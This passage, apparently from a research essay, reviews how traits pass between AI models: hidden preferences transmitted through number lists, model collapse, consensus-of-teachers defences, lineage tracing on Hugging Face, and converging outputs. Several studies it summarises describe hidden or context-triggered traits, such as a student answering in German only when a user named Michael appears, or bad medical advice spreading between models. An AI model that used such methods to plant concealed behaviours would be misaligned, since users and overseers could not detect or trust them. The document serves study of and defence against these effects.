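The digit network does not fit this description, because its starting weights could not recognise digits and the student learned to. When Cloud and colleagues gave that network more extra outputs, the student recovered almost all of the teacher's accuracy. The process may therefore come closer to copying when the student imitates more of the teacher's output. Filtered number lists, even 10,000 or 100,000 of them, show only a small part of what a teacher would do, which may be why mainly the broad outline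 of a preference survives. With data like these, a developer who kept choosing the teachers with the strongest preference for vermilion would probably end up with students that answer "red".

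## Learning from many sources instead of one

Each student in the owl lineages learned from a single teacher, as did nearly every model in the transmission chains. People rarely learn from only one source. A child who mishears a word from her father will probably hear it again from her mother, her friends and her neighbours. A population might therefore keep a trait even if each member transmits it badly.

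### One parent and several

Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, calculated how much learning from many sources helps. In their model, an individual either has a trait, such as a way of cracking nuts, or lacks it. A learner whose cultural parent has the trait acquires it with probability p. If every learner has one random parent, the share of individuals with the trait is multiplied by p each generation. At p = 0.9, a trait that everyone starts with remains in 35 per cent of individuals after ten generations, and it eventually disappears.

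Being useful gives a trait only limited protection against loss. If the trait multiplies how long its holders can act as parents by a, it persists only when a × p is above 1, which is Eigen's condition for a single unit. At p = 0.9, the trait persists with an advantage of just over 11 per cent, but it needs an advantage of 111 per cent to stay in 90 per cent of the population. Individual discovery can also make up the losses, but to keep the trait at 90 per cent, 47 per cent of those who failed to learn it from others would have to discover it alone. At that rate, nearly half the population would have the trait even if nobody had parents to learn it from.

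With n random parents, a learner gets n chances, and the share x in the next generation becomes

1 − (1 − px)ⁿ

When each student learns from several teachers, a trait can persist without any advantage, provided that p × n is above 1, where p is the chance of learning the trait from a teacher that has it and n is the number of teachers. With two teachers, p must exceed 0.5. With ten, a p of 0.23 is enough to keep the trait in 90 per cent of the population. If the 0.86 from the owl lineages were a value of p, the trait would vanish with one teacher per student and settle at 97 per cent with two.

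That calculation assumes that one successful lesson is enough and that the other lessons don't undo it. This seems reasonable for cracking nuts, since watching someone who can't do it doesn't undo what a learner has picked up from someone who can, but it is less reasonable for a preference. A student model trained on the outputs of an owl-loving teacher and an eagle-loving teacher learns from both, and the eagle data may weaken what the owl data taught.

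### Noise cancels and shared bias remains

Henrich and Boyd modelled learners choosing between two beliefs, A and B. Each learner observes several people, misjudges each one's belief with probability 0.2, and adopts whichever belief seems more common. If learners observe only one person each, a population in which everyone holds A will be 20 per cent B after one round of learning and will soon approach an even split. If they observe ten people each, only about 2 per cent adopt B in the first round. Two populations that start with different beliefs can then stay different, even though individuals often misjudge each other's beliefs.

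If 11 sources are each wrong 30 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 7.8 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the learner's own expectations distort every observation in the same direction, so that each reading is wrong 60 per cent of the time. The majority is then wrong more often as the learner consults more sources, about 75 per cent of the time with 11 and about 98 per cent with 101.

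Bias affects averaging slightly less than voting, but averaging doesn't remove it. If a learner reads every source's value as five points too low, the average will also be five points too low, however many sources there are. With either method, using many sources cancels noise but keeps shared bias.

The sources can also share mistakes that don't come from the learner. If 10 of the 30 percentage points of error come from a mistake that all 11 sources inherited, adding more sources with the same mistake cannot bring the majority's error below 10 per cent. Eleven fine-tuned versions of one base model may therefore count as far fewer than 11 independent sources.

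### What error correction costs

Voting removes improvements as readily as mistakes. If one source in 11 has a new variant and the learner reads all the sources correctly, the variant loses the vote ten to one. In a large population where 9 per cent hold the variant and each learner consults 11 random people, its share falls to about 0.02 per cent in one step. The variant would keep its 9 per cent share only if learners consulted its holders about 4.5 times as often as everyone else. If each learner instead copied one source exactly, any advantage would be enough for the variant to spread.

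Henrich and Boyd found that a belief whose holders are twice as successful spreads readily even among conformists who make many errors. But their model has only two beliefs, so misreading one always produces the other, and errors keep reintroducing whichever belief is rare. Errors would not do this for a new technique that nobody would arrive at by mistake.

If a trait is a quantity, such as the length of an answer, learners can average their sources instead of voting. With 11 sources, this is Jenkin's blending inheritance with 11 parents instead of two. If one source writes answers 110 words shorter than the others do, the learner's answers become only ten words shorter. If every learner averages 11 random sources, the variance among learners is one eleventh of the variance among the sources. In the moon model, where success depends on the trait through w = 1 + sx, the selection term is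 s times the variance, so selection in the next generation would be one eleventh as strong.

Enquist and colleagues found a similar loss among traits that don't blend. They simulated 100 individuals and six variants of a trait for 300 generations. The more parents each individual had, the more likely two random individuals were to have the same variant, and the biggest increase came between one parent and two. The variants were equally good, so one became common by luck.

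A population can also use its many members to improve a trait, by choosing among them. In Henrich and Boyd's third model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but the copies scatter with a spread β, and a few turn out better. The average skill changes at each step by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore grows when N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). This takes at least 12 learners if the typical loss is three times the spread, and at least 84 if it is five times. Random error helps, because without it no copy would surpass the original. Learners who averaged each other's copies would cancel the lucky errors along with the unlucky ones. How well many sources preserve or improve a trait thus depends on whether learners combine the sources or choose among them.

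### Adding to old data instead of replacing it

Developers combine sources whenever they mix training data. In the experiments on models that train on their own output, each model's text usually replaced the text before it, so each model had only one parent. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the earlier text with keeping it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on a collection of short children's stories. In each later generation, a new model trained either on the previous model's stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the original ones.

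Replacing the data raised the error on original stories from generation to generation, for every model and at both temperatures tested. Accumulating the data kept the error steady or lowered it. The larger size of the accumulated sets could be part of the reason, so the team also trained models on sets that grew at the same rate but contained only the latest model's output. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

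Keeping the old data limits the error of a simple learner that estimates an average. If each generation's data replace the previous data, each generation adds a full new sampling error to the estimate it inherited. If the data accumulate, the nth batch is 1/n of the total, so its error is scaled by 1/n and it adds 1/n² as much to the expected squared error as the first batch did. The sum of these contributions never exceeds 1.65 times the first. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

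| Training data for each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, fixed amount | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output only, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and all output so far | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The same pattern holds in linear regression. Elvis Dohmatob and others had already shown that if each model trains only on the latest output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when the amount of output is fixed, and with the logarithm of that number when the amount grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the error stays below a fixed bound if the original data and all later output remain in the training set.

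GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests the value of keeping a fixed starting point rather than the value of human writing. A bounded average error can also hide the loss of rare content. When the team trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation preserved broad differences such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated faces. The error in this experiment also kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement.

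### How little generated text does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied regression on a mixture of real data and synthetic data, which follow a slightly different rule. With very large training sets, the mixture adds an error of approximately

p² × mismatch

where p is now the synthetic share and the mismatch measures the squared difference between the two rules. A learner that gives a weight p to the wrong rule ends up a fraction p of the way toward it, and squaring that distance gives the formula.

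The extra error from synthetic data does not depend on the amount of data, so beyond some point a larger training set no longer helps. More data average out random noise, but not the bias that the synthetic data share. This happens even when only 1 per cent of the data are synthetic. Experiments with small image classifiers and with GPT-2, an early language model, agree with the theory.

A synthetic share of 1 per cent still adds an error of only a ten-thousandth of the mismatch. Suppose a developer's ordinary error is a hundredth of the mismatch with a million examples and falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. The two errors would then be equal at a hundred million examples. With far fewer, the synthetic share hardly matters.

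The two results are compatible because the teams define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser's team considers collapse avoided if a model's error stays bounded over the generations, while Dohmatob's team considers a model collapsed if its error stops falling as data are added. An error can stay bounded without continuing to fall. *Context Collapse* (2026) combines the findings to conclude that careful accumulation can prevent a catastrophe, but synthetic data still limit the benefits of scale.

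Other papers from 2026 study how much real data a developer needs and how to use it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that collapse is inevitable if generated data fully replace real data, and that keeping even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) derive guarantees for the minimum rate of fresh human data but call the exact ratio an open question. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) confirms that training on a mixture leaves a permanent error, and shows that training in two stages can avoid it, at least in linear regression.

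Human data that protect a model from errors also hold back its improvements. Xie and Hu describe each generation's training set as a mixture, with a share λ from the latest model and the rest from people. If the next model learns the average of this mixture, any departure from human writing is multiplied by λ in each generation. With 90 per cent generated text, an improvement loses half its strength in about seven generations. The human data dilute the improvement as ordinary mates do in Jenkin's argument, and a developer would have to keep selecting for it to make up the loss.

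When data accumulates across generations, an improvement that a developer makes to the tenth batch enters the simple averaging learner at a tenth of its strength. It doesn't fade afterwards, because all later batches come from models that already have it. Each new batch can change the model less than the one before, so a lineage that keeps all its data becomes more stable and harder to improve.

### Students with several teachers

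These experiments mix data from successive generations. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) mixed sources within one generation to test whether a student can learn what its teachers share without picking up their individual quirks. They fine-tuned copies of one base model, each on a different source's data, and had these teachers write new training text together, using a rule to combine their probabilities at each word. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on that text.

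The rule for combining the teachers' probabilities affects how much of one teacher's quirk survives. Suppose the base model gives a word a probability of 10 per cent, and one of two teachers raises this to 30 while the other leaves it unchanged. Averaging gives 20 per cent, so half of the quirk survives. Taking the lower of the two probabilities gives 10 per cent before rescaling, and the quirk disappears. Another of the team's rules changes the base model's probability only if all the teachers changed it in the same direction.

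In one test, both teachers had learned to end their answers with a joke, and each had picked up a hidden preference from number lists, one for pandas and the other for eagles. Under the rule that requires a shared direction, the student ended 86 per cent of its answers with a joke, while its two animal preferences together rose only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's. Students trained on the pooled data, or made by averaging the teachers' weight changes, kept more of the preferences.

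Rules that require teachers to agree remove useful traits as readily as harmful ones. When only three of four teachers had learned to tell jokes, requiring all four to agree removed the jokes from all 128 test answers, while requiring only three restored them in 104. But in another experiment, requiring only three let bad medical advice into 45 per cent of answers when three of the four teachers had learned to give it, and into 1 per cent when one had.

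Whether teachers agree depends on how finely their outputs are compared. When one teacher introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the rule that takes the lowest probability kept a joke marker in 5 of 128 answers. After the team let similar phrases support each other, the rule kept a marker in 111 of 128.

This method works only if the sources really differ. Narang and colleagues point out that one actor could pose as several sources and manufacture agreement. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds that the method stops minority traits from being expressed but does not prevent a model from learning them from any single set of data, so the separate teachers still acquire them.

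### Dilution that strengthens a trait

A hidden preference usually seems to weaken when a developer mixes the data carrying it with neutral data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that, for four animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, the student's preference changed more when more of its 10,000 training examples came from the teacher with the preference.

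Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found an exception. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for users who introduced themselves as Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. Although less than 5 per cent of the lists were now written under that instruction, the student answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

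Longer training does not explain this, because the same number of training steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. Clarke and colleagues think the contrast between the original and added lists matters. In the original lists, the number task and the name always occur together, so training can link German to the task, and that link has little effect on other questions. The added lists have the same task without the name or the German teacher, so the name becomes the distinguishing feature. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect, and removing the name from all the lists eliminated it.

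In this result, the student learned the German trait strongly in one context and left its other behaviour unchanged. The trait passed on more like an intact gene variant than a blend. Clarke and colleagues also trained one student to answer in five languages, each linked to a different name. If a student can tell its sources apart, it may inherit a rare trait that averaging would have erased. The trait then shows only in the right context, so a developer who selects models by their ordinary answers would neither favour nor remove it.

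Mixing can be uneven even without such a cue. Zhao and Zhong told each teacher model to love two colours at once, then trained a student on that teacher's numbers. When the two colours shifted the model's activations in opposing directions, 58 per cent of students became more likely to name one colour and less likely to name the other, compared with a control student. For colours with similar shifts, the figure was 22 per cent. Each pair came from a single teacher, so the results may differ when each colour has its own teacher.

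No study appears to have mixed hidden preferences from several teachers over more than one generation. Narang and colleagues pooled the panda and eagle data for one generation, and Vo and colleagues followed their owl lineages for ten generations with one teacher per student. An experiment could combine these designs by training each student on number lists from 11 models of the previous generation, where one, three or six of the first 11 are owl-lovers. If the lists blend, a single owl-lover's influence should be slight in the first students and soon vanish. If one good source is enough, as Enquist and colleagues assume, the preference should spread to most of the lineage.

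## What published models show outside the laboratory

In the experiments, researchers decided which model learned from which, but developers who publish models make that choice themselves. Many record it on Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to trace inheritance among 1.86 million models.

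### Family trees on Hugging Face

Every model on the site has metadata, a short structured description that can list its licence, main task, supported languages and the software behind it. A developer who starts from someone else's model can add a tag that names the parent. Laufer and colleagues downloaded the metadata and used these tags to link children to parents. One IBM language model heads a tree of 147 models across five generations. A few lines run to nearly 40 generations, but many families are little more than one popular model and its direct offspring.

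To measure how alike two models are, the team compared their descriptions. They counted the terms in each one and gave rare terms more weight, so that sharing an unusual training set counts for more than sharing the word "English". If v and w are the two lists of weighted counts,

similarity = v·w / (|v| |w|)

where |v| is the square root of the sum of v's squared entries. The result is 1 when two descriptions use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common. The team also tried two other measures, and repeated all three on the model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe their models. The main patterns were the same.

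Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. Random copying errors alone would produce the reverse. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction.

Their figures for single traits support this. The child's licence, which sets the terms on which others may use the model, differed from the parent's in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, or about 48,000 cases. For each pair of the 20 most common licences, the team noted which direction of change was more frequent, then searched for the ordering of licences that fits as many of these directions as possible. The best ordering fits 132 of 140 directions and 84 per cent of the individual changes, so roughly 7,500 changes went the other way. Companies' own restrictive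 licences, such as Google's for its Gemma models, mostly come early in the ordering, and permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 come later. Some of these changes may break the parent's terms, since the Gemma licence requires developers to pass on its conditions.

If changes were random, the best ordering would still fit at least half of them, because when an ordering fits fewer than half, its reverse fits more. Choosing the best of many orderings would raise the fit further by luck, so the figure of about half that Laufer and colleagues give as the most to expect from random changes is too low. Even so, luck is very unlikely to account for 132 out of 140.

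The task changed in 23 per cent of parent-child pairs, and 95 per cent of those changes followed the best-fitting ordering of tasks, which runs from general ones such as filling in missing words to specialised ones such as classification. Child models also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift toward English, and their model cards were about half as long.

### Pressure from the environment, or attraction?

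Laufer and colleagues suspect environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products and a preference for open licences that outweighs the fear of legal trouble. Such pressures could lead developers to build more often on parents with permissive licences, which would be selection. They could also lead developers to give a child a more permissive licence than its parent has. That would be change during transmission, and so attraction in the narrow sense, whatever the developer's motive. The directional results all compare a child with its parent, so they concern only attraction.

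In the Price equation, the transmission term is the average change from parent to child. The selection term is the share of permissive licences when each model counts once per child, minus their share among all models. The two terms could have opposite signs, because the most popular parents may be company models with restrictive licences. Suppose that 40 per cent of one generation has permissive licences, but only 30 per cent of the next generation descends from those models. The selection term is then −10 points. If 95 per cent of those children keep a permissive licence and 20 per cent of the other children switch to one, the next generation's permissive share is 42.5 per cent. Transmission has added 12.5 points, for a net rise of 2.5 points.

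The dataset has the figures needed for this calculation, because it links models to their children and records downloads and likes. Laufer and colleagues don't report the result, and nobody else appears to have calculated it. Downloads would be a poor substitute for numbers of children. The most downloaded model in their data detects explicit images, while the one with the most children, FLUX.1-dev, generates images.

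It is also unclear how much of this reflects changes in the models themselves. A developer can shorten a model's language list to "English" without affecting its ability to process French. Shared templates alone could produce the sibling result. About 30 per cent of derived models have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found such wording only among fine-tuned models and adapters, so it probably comes from the software people use to make them. If the same program fills in the metadata of two siblings, they will share terms that their parent lacks. One developer may also publish several versions of the same fine-tuned model. Comparing only siblings with different owners and different training software would remove most of these effects.

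### Lineages traced through behaviour and weights

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that naming a parent on such platforms is optional and unchecked. They tried to infer parents from the models' behaviour instead. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and a child that starts from its parent's weights keeps much of that rise. If model C fits the examples of every task that model B fits, plus exactly one more, B is probably C's parent.

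The team tested this on 25 trees they had built themselves from three base models and seven tasks. Most trees had seven models. The method identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing in a tree of seven. This is good evidence that a behavioural trait can last through several rounds of fine-tuning. However, the method needs a list of every task used in the tree, which is rarely available for published models.

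*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) measures an internal trait in published models. It scores attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a language model draws on, by how closely each head's activity is associated with staying true to the supplied text. The scores in Vicuna-7B, a language model, correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 with those in its LLaVA descendants, which also process images, but at only 0.04 to 0.08 with those in Mistral-7B, an unrelated model.

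Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of descent than these results suggest. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) borrowed a method from population genetics, treating each prompt as a gene and each continuation as a variant of that gene. From outputs alone, they correctly rebuilt the known family tree of five Mistral descendants. But across 111 open models, the method grouped OPT and Pythia models with a Falcon model, although different organisations had trained these from scratch. Yax and colleagues attribute the similarity to the training data, because each family had learned from some version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

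In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how large this effect can be. They gave 32 models 250 prompts and recorded the 20 tokens each model ranked most likely to follow each prompt. The score for a pair of models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either list, minus the models' overlap on unrelated prompts.

| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Score |
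|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its documented base | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same lineage group, different size | 36 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

Models that had only their data in common were as alike as parent and child. The first row covers only Pythia models, but Wu and colleagues found a similar likeness between Pythia and models that other organisations had trained on the same data, including one with a quite different architecture. Two Pythia models already resembled each other after less than 1 per cent of their training, when they could answer almost none of the factual prompts, so they can't have been alike merely because both had learned the right answers.

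Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the parents of five models that DeepSeek had made by training published models on the output of its R1 model. The true parent ranked first for only one of the five, though it was always in the top two. For two of the others, the closest match was a sibling, which the base model's developer had made by tuning the same base to follow instructions. For another, the closest match was a model also trained on R1's output, but from a different base.

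The sibling pattern also appears in behaviour, where model card templates can't explain it. One likely reason is that developers fine-tune most base models toward much the same goal of a helpful assistant. Five cases are too few to establish a general rule.

Overlapping data can make unrelated lineages look alike, so Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) test weights and behaviour together in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*. They subtract the child's weights from the suspected parent's and check that the difference accounts for what the child has gained or forgotten. Two models that only learned from the same data should fail this test.

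### Similar answers from separate models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" when describing a range of phone cases. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

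Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to different requests have a similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same request score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. A similarity of 0.75 between two models may therefore show little more than that both answered the same request. Some of the effect remains, since Jiang's pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

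Two later comparisons fit this picture. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) measured similarities of 0.78 to 0.88 between several model families when they retold the lessons of proverbs. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that answers from different models were nearly as close in meaning as repeated answers from one model, but differed much more in wording. Separate models share mostly the gist, which reconstruction would also preserve.

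Shared mistakes look like stronger evidence of a common source, as they are in medieval manuscripts. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

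Models can, however, choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question without copying, because they may tend to favour the same wrong options. If one wrong option on each question attracts 75 per cent of wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5 per cent each, two models that err independently will agree 59 per cent of the time when both are wrong (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²). The average figure therefore requires no copying. Particular pairs are harder to explain this way. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

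### Galton's problem

Researchers who study human societies have long faced this difficulty. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), Francis Galton remarked in 1889 that societies are not independent cases, because they share customs through common history and exchange. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes the same problem for languages. If fifty languages share a feature, the feature may suit human minds especially well, or the languages may all have inherited it from one ancestor or borrowed it from a neighbour.

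Shared training data or a shared teacher can make AI models alike, as a common ancestor would. Two models may both compare time to a river because they learned from the same human writing, or because both trained on text from a third model that favours the comparison. Neither case requires attraction. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) scores how closely models match in vocabulary and response templates, and treats a match as a sign that one learned from the other's output. But two models trained on a third model's output would also match, even if neither had learned from the other.

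Shared human training data create a further complication, because faithful copying and attraction can produce the same favourite answer. If 80 per cent of human metaphors for time were about rivers, a model that chose a river 80 per cent of the time would have copied its source accurately. If the human figure were 30 per cent, training would have greatly exaggerated the preference for rivers. Nobody knows the human figure. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus, and that Jiang's study had no human answers for comparison. They ran a small trial to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

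Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, come closer to separating the two explanations by changing what a model learns. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, 30 of which were metaphors on other topics. The model then clearly favoured certain metaphors for most of the five topics they tested. When they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model ignored it and compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its answers. One example of a metaphor that the model already favoured made that metaphor more common, but the model learned an implausible one only after seeing it five to seven times.

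The receiving model picks up traits that fit its existing tendencies and drops those that don't, so cultural attraction occurs at least during this kind of fine-tuning. A rare new variant would need many copies in the training data to survive it.

The expectations probably come from the earlier training of the base model. With a prompt that imitated an assistant's reply, the base version of Llama compared time to a river in 87 per cent of answers, while two other base models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, more often compared it to a thief. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that a metaphor's frequency in the training data doesn't by itself predict whether a model will favour it. That would point to attraction in the first stage of training too, but they did not examine those data directly and tested only metaphors.

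In a decisive experiment, researchers would train several models from scratch on text from which they had removed nearly all river metaphors for time. If the models still chose rivers, the attraction would have to come from how such models learn or from related ideas in the text. If they chose whatever the remaining text favoured, common data would explain the agreement. Shared meaningless phrases would help to detect a common teacher, because independent models should almost never arrive at the same one. It would also help to count separate origins instead of models, but researchers would need a record of shared data as well as shared weights.

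### Generated text in real training data

Such a record is becoming harder to keep because models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. According to Gilestro, synthetic data already dominate the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. They now also make up part of the much larger pre-training collections.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training a model with 400 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens of selected web data and synthetic data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic questions and answers, code reviews and rewritten programs among the sources for a collection of 10.6 trillion tokens. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a set of 486 billion tokens that a language model produced by rephrasing web pages. If several developers train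 on it, their models will pick up the same generator's habits even if they share no weights.

Some generated text also enters training data without anyone planning it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for errors in the software that detects generated text. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has lately been growing by about eight percentage points a year. It was 11.6 per cent on the most central sites, measured by links from other well-linked sites, and 27.5 per cent on the least central. The share in training sets may differ, since developers filter pages before using them.

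For selection to act on text, some passages would have to be more likely than others to get through developers' filters, influence a model and reappear in its output. A filter that prefers well-linked sites would admit less generated text than the overall figure suggests. Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models to increasingly shape the style of later ones, but they measured how common generated text is, not which habits it contains. Nobody appears to have followed a recognisable habit from one model into public text and then into an unrelated model, or compared how well different habits spread.

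The prompts that users share with each other should be easier to study. Counting the copies of each version would measure selection, and comparing each copy with its source would measure inheritance. Nobody seems to have done this for prompts yet, although researchers have measured how often Facebook users changed the posts they copied by hand.
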